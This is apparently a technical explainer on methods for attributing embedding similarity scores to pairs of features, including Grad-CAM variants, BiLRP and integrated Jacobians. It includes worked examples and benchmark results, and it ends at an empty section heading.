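The score is the mean of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which is 0.5. If each entry is divided by 4, the table is a pair attribution that satisfies completeness. The row sums then give A's heat map, 0.5 and 0, which is the same as Grad-CAM's, and the column sums give B's, 0.25 and 0.25. Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019) plot these sums in *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*. Zhu and colleagues also plot single rows, which show where in B one position of A matches.

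Dividing every entry by the lengths of the two embeddings gives the contributions to the cosine. A's embedding (0.5, 0.5) has length 0.71 and B's has length 1, so each of the two matching pairs contributes 0.25/0.71 = 0.35 and the cosine is 0.71. The pattern of the table stays the same, but a zero no longer means that a position has no effect. If A's right position becomes (0, 0), A's embedding becomes (0.5, 0) and the cosine rises to 1, because the right position had made A's embedding longer in a direction that B's lacks.

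With max pooling, only the position with a channel's highest value counts. Stylianou and colleagues keep that value, split it equally between tied positions and set the rest to zero. In the example, A's pooled vector is (1, 1) and B's is (1, 0), so the dot product is 1. B's two positions tie on channel 1 and get 0.5 each. A's left position contributes 0.5 with each of them, which adds up to 1. A position just below the maximum gets no credit, even if it would become the maximum once the top position was masked. Plain Grad-CAM has the opposite problem because it gives a channel the same weight at every position.

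Many encoders have more layers after pooling. A fully connected layer can be handled by applying its weights to each position's vector before pooling. Its biases add terms that depend on only one image or on neither. For ReLU, Zhu and colleagues record which entries it set to zero for this input and treat that pattern as fixed. The sum is then exact for this pair, but it cannot be used to predict how the score would change with a different input.

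Stylianou and colleagues also tested whether a few channels could explain a match. Across 1,000 pairs of photographs of the same person, the ten largest contributions made up less than 30% of the score. Keeping only 50 of 2,048 channels, as Chen and colleagues do, may therefore leave out much of what the network compared.

### Finding the bird and finding the match

The usual test of these heat maps uses photographs of 200 bird species with a box drawn around each bird. Researchers draw a second box around the largest highlighted area and count it as correct if the overlap is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. Zhu and colleagues report 16.7% accuracy for Grad-CAM on the cosine, 48.3% for Grad-CAM on the dot product and 50.6% for their decomposition. Including the terms from constants lowered the decomposition's accuracy to 44.9%.

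The gap between the cosine and the dot product is large enough to settle which gradient to use. The decomposition's lead is less certain, because each method was scored at the brightness threshold that suited it best. At a threshold of 0.5, Grad-CAM on the dot product was slightly ahead of the decomposition, 47.0% to 45.8%. Human raters preferred the decomposition, 41.1% to 25.2%, but they judged which map looked more reasonable, and a faithful map of a badly trained network can look unreasonable.

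Liao and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on another network that uses the cosine:

| Method | Depends on the partner? | Average overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the cosine (CG-RAM) | Yes | 25.2% | 20.2% |
| Ranking Activation Map (RAM) | No | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Decomposition | Yes | 52.9% | 58.8% |
| SFAM | Yes | 55.7% | 69.1% |

SFAM did best, but RAM, which weights the channels by the image's own features and ignores the partner, did slightly better than the decomposition. This suggests that a method can find the bird without finding what makes the pair match, so SFAM's lead is weak evidence that it explains similarity. When Liao and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, the map changed. The map therefore depends on more than the image, but it could still ignore the partner.

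Zhu and colleagues have a better test for matches. They took a street panorama and an aerial photograph of the same place, rotated the aerial photograph and tried to recover the angle from the heat maps. One method used ordinary maps and compared the brightest point in each image. The other started from the brightest point in the panorama and looked up its best match in the aerial photograph. In one example with a true angle of 30°, the first method gave 212°, because the two points lay on different objects, and the second gave 32°. Over 8,884 test pairs, the first method came within 3.5° in less than 12% of cases and the second in more than 16%, while guessing would succeed in about 2%. Both methods often missed by 180°, since a road looks much the same in either direction.

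### Models that compare positions by design

Some models skip pooling and compute the score from the matches themselves. *ColBERT* (Khattab and Zaharia, 2020) keeps one vector for every token of a query and a document. It finds the highest dot product between each query token and any document token, then adds up these maxima:

score = the sum over query tokens i of the maximum over document tokens j of q_i · d_j.

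If A's vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the query and B's are the document, the maxima are 1 and 0, so the score is 1. With B as the query, both maxima are 1 and the score is 2, so swapping the texts changes the score. BERTScore, a measure for checking machine translations, averages the maxima in each direction and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Here the averages are 0.5 and 1, so the result is 0.67.

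These models need no separate attribution method, because each query token's similarity to its best match is a term in the score. But some terms don't correspond to a word. *LEMUR* (2026) notes that most such models pad short queries with mask tokens, whose best matches are also included in the sum. *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) adds a similarity between whole-text vectors to the sum over tokens, so showing only the matched words would omit part of its score.

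Showing only the best match for each word leaves out the near-misses, but these seem to add little for telling documents apart. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (2026) compared the lower-ranked similarities of right and wrong documents in two current models and found no significant difference.

The same approach works for images. *Do All Visual Tokens Matter Equally?* (2026) describes retrieval models that match each query word with its most similar image token and average the results. These models need more storage because they keep many vectors for each image instead of one. For faces, Huber and colleagues describe xCos, which adds a small convolution to a face encoder so that the features keep their positions. It computes a cosine at each position and an attention map of weights, and its score is the weighted sum of the cosines. In the example, the cosines are 1 on the left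 and 0 on the right. With equal weights the score is 0.5, and with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.9.

### When a position no longer stands for its part of the input

All these methods assume that a position in the last layer represents the corresponding part of the input. But by that layer, each position usually contains information from much of the image or text. Photograph B in the example has the vector (1, 0) at both positions, but its two halves could still be different. Suppose the left half produces (2, 0), the right half is blank and produces (0, 0), and the next layer gives each position the average of the two. Both positions are then (1, 0), and the decomposition credits the right position with half of the score, although its vector comes entirely from the left half of the photograph.

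In text encoders, self-attention does this mixing by letting every token draw on the others. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) measured how much each input token contributes to the vector at its own position. In the first three layers, that token was always the largest contributor, but in later layers the context mixed in strongly. Even so, the vector could often still be traced back to its original token. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) finds that deep layers are hard to interpret in terms of the input tokens. Opitz and colleagues therefore warn that an alignment of last-layer vectors is not an alignment of input words, and could mislead a reader who treats it as one.

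Moeller and colleagues measured how badly the shortcut can fail on CLIP. They tested their own method, integrated Jacobians, and Interaction-CAM, a version of Grad-CAM for pairs. They selected the name of an object in a caption and checked whether the image patch with the highest attribution lay inside the object's bounding box. They also ran the deletion test on image patches.

| Method | Correct patch | Deletion (lower is better) |
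|---|---|---|
| Dot products in the output layer | 21.4% | 23.97 |
| Dot products in the second-last layer | 38.1% | 20.91 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6% | 21.04 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0% | 16.33 |
| Random order | – | 20.47 |

Dot products in the output layer did worse than a random order on deletion. They were at a disadvantage in this test because CLIP does not average its positions, so the products do not add up to its score. Mixing also explains only part of the result. Integrated Jacobians attributed the score to the same second-last layer in which dot products found the right patch 38.1% of the time. Both methods started from equally mixed vectors, and the dot products did worse mainly because they ignore what the network does with those vectors afterwards. An average-pooled encoder has no such later steps, so these results do not show that the exact decomposition would fail as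 badly.

The main argument for last-layer methods is their speed. Opitz and colleagues recommend ColBERT for quickly showing which parts of a query and a document matched, because it needs no backward pass. Methods that trace the score further back need one backward pass per embedding entry for each input. For someone inspecting thousands of matches, a rough map can be enough to suggest what to check. Zhu and colleagues, for example, searched for people with shoes like those in a query photograph and got a picture with no shoes in it. The row for the shoes showed a match with a red purse. Masking the purse would test that explanation with little computation.

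### Encoding each patch separately

RRFNet, the network in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, avoids mixing by cutting up the photograph before encoding it. One version takes 33 patches of 28 × 28 pixels from a face of 112 × 112 pixels, encodes each patch with the same weights and averages the results. The score is an exact sum over 33 × 33 = 1,089 pairs of patches, divided by the embeddings' lengths, and each patch's vector contains information only from that patch. Neighbouring patches share half their pixels, so the explanation is not precise to a single patch.

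Restricting the patches barely reduced accuracy. This version averaged 95.07% over seven face datasets, compared with 95.09% for ArcFace with the same training data. Comparing all pairs of positions helps because matching patches are often in different places. Among photographs of the same person, a patch's best match was in the same place 46% of the time on Labeled Faces in the Wild, but only 20% of the time when one photograph was frontal and the other a profile. xCos, which compares only corresponding positions, would miss most of these matches.

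Insertion and deletion on Labeled Faces in the Wild gave these results, with the time per pair on an ordinary processor:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, random map | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.11 |
| ArcFace with xSSAB | 0.660 | 0.481 | 0.52 |
| ArcFace with xFace | 0.787 | 0.282 | 61 |
| xCos | 0.647 | 0.250 | 0.09 |
| RRFNet, 28-pixel patches | 0.822 | 0.199 | 0.29 |

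RRFNet did best on both tests and was about 200 times faster than xFace. However, RRFNet and xCos explain their own scores, not ArcFace's, so part of the difference in test results may come from how each network responds to missing pixels. RRFNet also took 81 hours to train, compared with 17 for ArcFace, and it cannot explain a match that another network has already made.

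## Tracing the score back to pairs of features with BiLRP

BiLRP, introduced by Eberle and colleagues in 2020, traces the score back through every layer and divides it among pairs of pixels or words. This avoids the mixing problem of last-layer vectors. BiLRP also improves on Hessian×Product, a simpler method that gives erratic results in deep networks.

### Hessian×Product

Hessian×Product extends the linear encoder's sum over pairs of features to nonlinear encoders whose score is a dot product:

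attribution of the pair (i, j) = x_i × x'_j × (second derivative of the score with respect to x_i and x'_j).

The second derivative measures how much a small change in x'_j alters the effect of x_i on the score. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives. A pair gets a large attribution only if both features are present and the effect of one on the score depends on the other. In practice, one computes gradient times input on both inputs for each embedding entry, then multiplies every number for x by every number for x'. This gives one table per embedding entry, and the tables are then added together.

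Eberle and colleagues prove that the method is complete for encoders whose embedding grows in proportion to the input, such as ReLU networks without constants, with or without max pooling. In the earlier example with a constant, the method accounts for only the 4 out of 9 that come from pairs of features.

Even a complete attribution can be useless. Suppose an encoder has a single embedding entry,

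e(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 10 × max(0, x_1 − x_2).

The input (1, 1.01) has the embedding 2.01 and the gradient (1, 1). The input (1.01, 1) is almost the same and has the embedding 2.11, but its gradient is (11, −9), because the ReLU has switched on. Comparing each input with an exact copy of itself gives these attributions:

| Pair of features | Input (1, 1.01) | Input (1.01, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First with first | 1.00 | 123.43 |
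| First with second | 1.01 | −99.99 |
| Second with first | 1.01 | −99.99 |
| Second with second | 1.02 | 81.00 |
| Score | 4.04 | 4.45 |

Both columns add up to the score, but changing each feature by 0.01 has turned four similar numbers into huge ones that nearly cancel. A deep network contains many such switches. Its gradient becomes larger, more variable and less informative with each added layer, which researchers call shattering.

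### Passing relevance back one layer at a time

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to explain classifiers, treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the units of one layer after another, down to the input, without relying on the gradient of the whole network. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the central property as conservation, meaning that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. When conservation holds all the way to the input, it is the same property as completeness.

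In the version that BiLRP uses, a unit k passes its relevance to each unit j below it in proportion to

a_j × (w_jk + γ × max(0, w_jk)),

where a_j is the output of unit j and w_jk is the weight that connects it to k. The setting γ, which is zero or more, gives extra influence to positive weights. With γ = 0, the rule reproduces gradient times input for ReLU networks without constants.

The unstable input (1.01, 1) illustrates the effect of γ. The encoder has two hidden units, x_1 + x_2 = 2.01 and max(0, x_1 − x_2) = 0.01. The second has a weight of 10, so the embedding of 2.11 splits into relevances of 2.01 and 0.10. The first unit's relevance splits into 1.01 for x_1 and 1.00 for x_2. The second unit's relevance is divided in proportion to 1.01 and −1, which add up to only 0.01, so with γ = 0 the shares are 10.1 and −10. With γ = 1, the positive weight counts double, the proportions become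 2.02 and −1, and the shares are 0.20 and −0.10. In total, the two features get 1.21 and 0.90 with γ = 1, compared with 11.11 and −9 with γ = 0.

### From single units to pairs

BiLRP applies the same rule to pairs of units, one from each input. If R_kk' is the relevance of unit k for x together with unit k' for its partner, the pair (j, j') in the layer below receives

R_jj' = the sum over all k and k' of (share of j in k) × (share of j' in k') × R_kk'.

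At the output layer, each entry of one embedding pairs only with the same entry of the other, and the pair's relevance is the product of the two entries. Eberle and colleagues derive the propagation rule from a Taylor expansion at a point where both units are barely active. At that point, terms that involve only one of the two inputs vanish, leaving the terms that involve both. They prove that the attributions add up to the similarity score in ReLU networks without bias terms, and that setting γ = 0 gives Hessian×Product.

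Following every pair through the network would be hopeless, since a layer of 10,000 units has 100 million pairs. But each step multiplies a share from one input by a share from the other, so the two inputs can be handled separately:

BiLRP(x, x') = the sum over embedding entries m of LRP(e_m, x) ⊗ LRP(e_m, x').

The symbol ⊗ is the outer product, a table of every number in one list times every number in the other. The example has one entry, with LRP values (1.21, 0.90) for both copies. The table contains 1.46, 1.09, 1.09 and 0.81, which add up to the score of 4.45.

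### What it costs

BiLRP needs one backward pass per embedding entry for each input, so a pair of embeddings with h entries each needs 2h passes. In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle report that this takes about two minutes for a pair of sentences with 768-entry embeddings on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. Opitz and colleagues add that memory use grows quickly with input length. They still consider BiLRP a good choice when a search index needs one vector per text and the encoder should stay unchanged.

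The LRP values of one input don't depend on its partner, so they can be computed once and reused in every pair. For 1,000 photographs and 100 embedding entries, 100,000 passes are enough to explain any of the 499,500 possible pairs. Recomputing the values for each pair would take almost 100 million passes.

Eberle and colleagues measured the similarity of two images as the dot product of their activations at layer 31 of VGG-16, a standard image classifier at the time. For an image of 128 × 128 pixels, that layer has 512 maps of 4 × 4 positions, so the embedding has 8,192 entries and explaining a pair would take 16,384 passes. They added a layer of random weights that reduces the embedding to 100 entries and the number of passes to 200, and found the explanations detailed enough.

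A random projection of this kind preserves dot products only on average. For vectors of length 1 and normally distributed weights, the typical error with 100 entries is between 0.10 and 0.14. BiLRP explains the projected score, so when a pair is close to a threshold, it's worth checking that the projected score is near the original.

The resulting table is also too large to read, with 268 million pairs of pixels. Summing over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels reduces it to 65,536 pairs of blocks and preserves completeness. The usual picture, in which lines connect the two images, does not preserve completeness because it omits weak links and caps strong ones. A match that rests on many small contributions can disappear from the picture.

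### Counting matching digits

To test BiLRP against a known answer, Eberle and colleagues wrote a program that counts the matches between two sequences of six digits. They then trained a network to reproduce the count, with two hidden layers of 100 units and an embedding of 50 entries. Its mean squared error fell to 0.001. The correct explanation is a 6 × 6 table that marks the matching digits, and they measured agreement with it by cosine similarity, averaged over many examples:

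| Method | Agreement with the correct table |
|---|---|
| Saliency (squared product of the two feature values) | 0.31 |
| Curvature (squared second derivative) | 0.30 |
| Hessian×Product | 0.77 |
| BiLRP, γ = 0.09 | 0.89 |

Saliency doesn't depend on the network, while curvature does but doesn't take into account which digits are present. Hessian×Product uses both the network and the digits but adds spurious negative links, most of which BiLRP removes. The best γ was small but not zero, and finding it required knowing the correct answer, which isn't available for a real encoder. For VGG-16, Eberle and colleagues lowered γ from 0.5 near the input to 0 in the top layers.

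The test also assumes that two models with the same outputs should have the same explanation, but BiLRP does not guarantee that they will. Rewriting the earlier encoder as max(11x_1 − 9x_2, x_1 + x_2) leaves the embedding of every input unchanged. Hessian×Product gives the same table for both versions, because derivatives depend only on the function. With γ = 1, LRP gives the features of (1.01, 1) the values 3.55 and −1.44 in the new version, compared with 1.21 and 0.90 in the old one. So γ makes explanations more stable for a given network but also makes them depend on the network's implementation.

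*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) shows a similar problem with attention. It compares two small networks that have the same weights and differ only in the order in which they multiply three matrices. Both networks produce the same output, but their LRP attributions differ.

### What BiLRP showed about VGG-16

Some of the matches in VGG-16 were expected, such as those between the eyes of two birds or the fronts of two aeroplanes, but others were not. In one pair of photographs, each showing a large animal, most of the similarity came from a small white calf at the edge of the first photograph.

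Eberle and colleagues then tested whether the network recognised a scene despite movement. Their measure divides the average score of neighbouring video frames by the average score of all pairs of frames. It rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 4.00 at layer 31, which suggests that higher layers cope better with movement. For a diver turning in the air, BiLRP attributed the score to the parts of her body. But for a footballer taking a corner, much of it came from the stationary corner flag, and for a golfer, from a small red object in the grass. The high measure was therefore partly due to objects that hadn't moved. Eberle and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

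BiLRP also suggested which layer to use for a new task. On faces, the matches at layer 31 were narrow, mostly eyes or nose, while those at layer 17 covered more of the face. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the top layer had discarded too much, and tested this by training a simple classifier on the activations of each layer:

| Task | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
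| Faces of 605 people | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Faces of 61 people | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Illustrations from old textbooks | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Layer 17 was the most accurate on all three tasks, as the explanations had suggested. How much accuracy would fall at layer 31 was less predictable from them. Matches on the illustrations also became narrower at layer 31, yet accuracy on that task barely changed. Part of the loss on faces may come from resolution, since layer 31 represents a 64 × 64 pixel face with a grid of only 2 × 2 positions.

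### Matching astronomical tables

Historians of science want to know which early modern textbooks copied their astronomical tables from one another. Few people can judge whether two tables contain the same information, so labelled pairs are scarce. Eberle and colleagues built an encoder that needs only a few hundred labelled digits. It locates the digits on a scanned page, combines neighbours into two-digit sequences from 00 to 99, and adds up how strongly it detects each sequence across the page. If "25" occurs twice on one page and three times on another, it contributes about 6 to the dot product, wherever it appears on each page.

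Eberle and colleagues applied BiLRP to two tables with the same content. Their encoder matched the right digits, even when they were at different positions on the page. VGG-16 at layer 17 did not distinguish between the digits, and part of its similarity score came from the tables' borders. They concluded from this one pair that their encoder was better for the task.

A single pair can expose a fault but can't show how much it matters across a collection. *Historical insights at scale* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2024) later provided that evidence by applying the approach to about 10,000 pages of tables from 359 textbook editions. In a test of grouping identical tables, the paper's own encoder produced groups that were 90% pure, compared with 64% for VGG-16.

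### Adapting the rules to text encoders

Transformers multiply and divide by quantities that depend on the input. Layer normalisation, for instance, divides a token's values by their spread, so gradient times input adds up to zero, as it did for the cosine. Vasileiou and Eberle use the same remedy and treat the divisor as a constant during the backward pass, along with the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, they distribute relevance in proportion to the activations, and everywhere else they use γ = 0. None of these changes affects the encoder's output.

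A drawback of holding the attention weights constant is that a token gets no relevance for its effect on those weights. Suppose one token attends to another with a weight of 0.8, and the other has a value of 5. The resulting relevance of 4 goes entirely to that value, even if a third token raised the weight from 0.2 to 0.8.

To test the explanations against a known answer, Vasileiou and Eberle trained BERT, a widely used language model, to count the nouns that two sentences share. BiLRP's average agreement with the correct links was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for simple dot products of the token vectors and 0.62 for Hessian×Product.

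They also emptied a sentence and restored its tokens in order of attribution, measuring how far its embedding remained from the original. The table gives the area under that curve for 1,379 sentence pairs, where lower is better:

| Encoder | Random order | Token vectors | Hessian×Product | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 |
| Multilingual BERT | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 |
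| SBERT | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 |
| SGPT | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 |

On BERT and SBERT, Hessian×Product did no better than a random order, which shows how much gradient noise can harm a method that looks sound in theory. BiLRP did best throughout, though only by a small margin on SGPT. This test ranks each token by its total over all tokens in the other text, so it checks the table's row sums, not the individual links. The evidence for the links comes from the noun test.

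### What text encoders matched

Vasileiou and Eberle added up the links by part of speech over the same sentence pairs. In BERT with average pooling and no training on similarity, the strongest link was between the two sentences' separator tokens. Every input ends with one, so this link is little evidence of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The link was much weaker in SBERT, which is trained to compare sentences. SBERT's similarity scores had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings, compared with 0.47 for BERT. In both models, links between nouns and between nouns and verbs were among the strongest. These are totals, so common parts of speech tend to rank higher. Averaging per link instead brought out rarer matches in SBERT, such as "yes" with "yes".

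Multilingual BERT's similarity scores correlated less with human ratings when the two sentences were in different languages (0.25 to 0.36) than when they were in the same language (0.47 to 0.59). For English and German, BiLRP showed that links between nouns and between verbs were weaker across languages, which suggests that the encoder often failed to match a word with its translation.

On biomedical sentences, BERT and SBERT relied heavily on matching repeated or related words, such as "cancer" with "cancer". Their scores were accurate for pairs that experts considered similar but less accurate for dissimilar pairs. Word matching is poor at detecting when two sentences about cancer make different claims.

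### Finding shortcuts in image encoders

The most convincing use of BiLRP so far combines it with changes to the images and the encoder. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for correct matches made for the wrong reasons. The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

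One encoder, a version of CLIP for medical images called PubMedCLIP, gave high scores to pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients, but BiLRP traced the similarity to text printed on the scans. A classifier built on its embeddings was 88.6% accurate overall but only 75.2% accurate on the more varied of the two collections in the test, where it wrongly flagged 40% of the scans without COVID-19.

CLIP had a similar weakness with trucks. For two photographs of rubbish trucks, part of the score came from a logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders that learn by comparing altered copies of the same photograph, relied on the truck itself. Kauffmann and colleagues then inserted the logo into every test image, so that it no longer helped to identify the type of truck:

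| Encoder | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without its most text-sensitive channels | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |

Only the encoder that BiLRP had linked to the logo lost accuracy, and removing the channels that responded most to text restored it. These results support BiLRP's explanation much more strongly than a plausible picture alone would.

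The results for fish are less clear. BiLRP showed that all three encoders matched the people in the photographs and largely ignored the fish. On images that all contained people, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins and from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR. But it also fell by 2 points for an ordinary classifier trained on labels, so some of these images may be harder to classify.

### Newer relatives of BiLRP

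BiLRP links features across two inputs but not within one. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) uses relevance propagation to measure links between tokens of a single prompt in Gemma 3 language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It checks whether token pairs that people marked as related rank among the strongest links. The paper explains a language model's output rather than a similarity score, but a similar approach could add the links within each input that BiLRP omits.

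*Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (Shrack, Haucke and colleagues, 2025) introduces PAIR-X, which avoids running one backward pass per embedding entry. It helps ecologists check whether two photographs show the same animal. PAIR-X compares the vectors at each position of a middle layer and pairs a position in one image with a position in the other if each is the other's closest match. It then uses LRP to compute each position's relevance to the cosine similarity, and multiplies the two relevances in each pair. It keeps the 20 pairs with the highest products and traces their positions back to the pixels, which takes about 40 partial backward passes regardless of the embedding's length.

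These products are not shares of the score. Two matched positions with relevances of 0.3 and 0.2 have a product of 0.06 even if the encoder's later layers never compared them. PAIR-X therefore trades completeness for speed and a picture that people can check.

In interviews, experts in identifying animals unanimously preferred PAIR-X to existing explanations. Shrack and colleagues also measured whether the feature matches fit a single change of viewpoint, as they should if both photographs show the same animal. Among pairs with similar scores, this measure helped to distinguish photographs of the same animal from photographs of different animals in 29 of 35 datasets. It worked well for giraffes, which have distinctive patterns, but not for dogs. However, the measure uses all the feature matches before LRP has selected any, so it supports the matching step and not the relevance scores.

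## Attributing the score to pairs of features with integrated Jacobians

BiLRP applies its rules layer by layer, so rewriting the encoder can change BiLRP's table even if the encoder's output stays the same. Integrated Jacobians, which Möller and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid this problem by using only derivatives of the embedding. The method extends integrated gradients from one input to two.

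Integrated gradients averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Multiplying that average by the feature's change from its baseline value gives attributions that add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the baseline and the input.

### From one input to two

For a pair of inputs a and b with baselines a₀ and b₀, the starting point is the double difference, with whole baselines in place of masked parts:

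s(a, b) − s(a₀, b) − s(a, b₀) + s(a₀, b₀).

The first two terms give the effect of replacing a₀ with a when the partner is b, and the other two subtract the same effect when the partner is b₀. Each effect is an integral of the score's derivative as the first input moves from a₀ to a. The change in that effect as the partner moves from b₀ to b is a second integral, so the double difference equals a double integral of the score's second derivative.

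The derivation so far holds for any smooth model with two inputs. The next step requires the score to be a dot product, the sum over embedding entries k of e_k(a) × e_k(b). The derivative of each factor involves only that factor's input, so for each k the double integral splits into a product of two single integrals, each of which can follow its own straight line.

The Jacobian of an encoder is the table of derivatives of every embedding entry with respect to every input feature. Its average along the line from the baseline to the input is the integrated Jacobian, J. The result is

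attribution of the pair (i, j) = (a − a₀)_i × (the sum over k of J_ki(a) × J_kj(b)) × (b − b₀)_j.

The attributions for all pairs add up to the double difference. A computer estimates each average from points, or steps, along the line. With 50 steps per input, computing the averages separately requires derivatives at 100 points instead of 2,500 combinations of points.

### When the score does not split

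A cross-encoder reads both texts in one network, so the words of one text affect the vectors of the other, and the derivative for one input depends on the other input. For example, the score (x + y)³ has the second derivative 6(x + y), which is not a function of x multiplied by a function of y. With x = 2, y = 3 and baselines of zero, the double integral still gives the right answer, 90, which equals the double difference 125 − 27 − 8 + 0. But computing it requires evaluating the derivative at combinations of points from both lines.

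Separate encoders are not enough either if the last step is more complicated than a dot product. For example, the learned scoring layer of Koch's 2015 network mixes the two embeddings in a way that does not split. *An attribution method for classification tasks in Siamese models* (2024), a thesis on judging the logical relation between two sentences, uses a bilinear scoring layer, which does split. It multiplies entries of one embedding by entries of the other and by learned weights.

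*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* applies an attribution method twice, a more general approach that also works for models that do not split. With integrated gradients, this matches the existing method Integrated Hessians. It also covers pairs of features within one input, but it can divide the same score differently from integrated Jacobians.

### A worked example with one feature

Suppose an encoder squares its single feature, so e(x) = x². The inputs 2 and 3 have embeddings 4 and 9, and their score is 36. The baseline is 0.

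The derivative of x² is 2x. Its average is 2 between 0 and 2, and 3 between 0 and 3. The only pair of features is therefore attributed (2 × 2) × (3 × 3) = 36, which is the whole score. Hessian×Product uses the derivatives at the inputs, 4 and 6, and gives (2 × 4) × (3 × 6) = 144.

More steps bring the second answer closer to the first. With steps at equal distances, ending at the input:

| Steps | Average derivative for 2 | Average derivative for 3 | Attribution |
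|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 144 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 81 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 43.56 |
| 50 | 2.04 | 3.06 | 37.45 |
| No limit | 2 | 3 | 36 |

Integrated Hessians assigns 18 to the pair and 9 to each input alone. The total is again 36, but the individual inputs receive part of the product because this method moves both away from zero together.

Averaging does not stabilise every unstable gradient. The ReLU encoder from the discussion of BiLRP, x_1 + x_2 + 10 × max(0, x_1 − x_2), has the gradient (11, −9) at every point between zero and the input (1.01, 1). The average is therefore also (11, −9), and integrated Jacobians with a baseline of zeros give the same erratic table as Hessian×Product. They can improve on Hessian×Product only where the gradient varies along the line, as it usually does in encoders with constants and normalisation layers.

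### Exact and approximate versions

In the worked example, the baseline's embedding was zero, so the double difference equalled the score. Real encoders rarely map a black image or a row of padding tokens to zero. Suppose the encoder is x² + 1 instead. The inputs 2 and 3 now have embeddings 5 and 10 and a score of 50, while the baseline has the embedding 1. The double difference is 50 − 10 − 5 + 1 = 36. The method still returns 36, because adding a constant doesn't change the derivatives, and the remaining 14 is not attributed to any pair of features.

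The exact version changes the encoder to remove all three baseline terms. It subtracts the baseline's embedding from every embedding, which turns x² + 1 back into x², and the attributions add up to the new score of 36. The baseline's own embedding becomes a vector of zeros, which has no direction, so the exact version also replaces the cosine with the dot product. A text's score with itself is therefore no longer always 1.

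Since 36 is not the original 50, the modified encoder can rank pairs differently, and Möller and colleagues had to train it again. They used a standard collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings and measured the rank correlation between scores and ratings, multiplied by 100. The first two encoders in the table had already learned to compare sentences, while the other three had only learned language modelling:

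| Encoder | Standard, cosine | Exact version, cosine | Exact version, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 87.6 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| S-distillRoBERTa | 86.3 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| MPNet | 86.3 | 85.1 | 80.4 |
| distillRoBERTa | 84.6 | 80.4 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.1 | 77.7 | 68.8 |

The attributions add up exactly to the dot product, and the correlation for that score was 82.6, 5 points below the standard encoder's 87.6. Möller and colleagues call the drop in performance modest because the best model lost only 1.7 points, to 85.9, when the score was the cosine.

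The approximate version does not change the encoder or its training. It assumes that three scores are close to zero: the first baseline with the second input, the first input with the second baseline, and the two baselines with each other. Opitz and colleagues report that its attributions correlate sufficiently with the exact ones. They recommend the exact version to anyone who must also state how trustworthy an explanation is, because in that version the difference between the sum of the attributions and the score measures the numerical error.

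Agreement between the two versions does not show that the neglected scores are small. If a Siamese network uses the cosine and both inputs share a baseline, one of these scores is the baseline's cosine with itself, which is 1. If the baseline's cosine with each input is zero, the attributions for a pair that scores 0.80 add up to 1.80. With CLIP, that score may not be large, because it compares two different baselines, a black image and a padding text. Computing all three scores takes only one extra run of the encoder per baseline, so there is little reason to assume their values.

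### How many steps a sentence encoder needs

A text encoder represents each token as a vector of several hundred numbers. Möller and colleagues add up the attributions over these numbers to get one value for each pair of tokens. They can also start from a middle layer instead of the input. The line then runs between the baseline's vectors and the text's vectors at that layer.

For S-MPNet, the number of steps needed depended heavily on the layer. With 50 steps, attributions to layer 9 differed from the score by 0.005 on average. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps to reach an error of 0.002, and for layers closer to the input the error had not started to converge after 2,500. RoBERTa is equally deep, but even attributions to its input were off by only 0.01 at 2,500 steps. A user therefore has to measure the error for each new encoder instead of copying the number of steps from a paper.

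Each step needs one gradient per embedding entry. With 768 entries and 50 steps, one text needs 38,400 gradients, although a graphics card can process many steps at once. An embedding with 4,096 entries would need more than five times as many. As with BiLRP, a system can store the result for one text and reuse it in other pairs.

Attributing the score to later layers takes less computation, but the vectors there already mix information from several tokens. Attributions at the output layer also miss part of what the encoder does. In one sentence pair, the attributions at layers 7 and 11 showed the word "poorly" lowering the score, but those at the output layer did not. Across 1,000 pairs, 38% of the attributions at layer 11 were negative, while 95% of those at the output layer were positive.

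### What the attributions showed about sentence encoders

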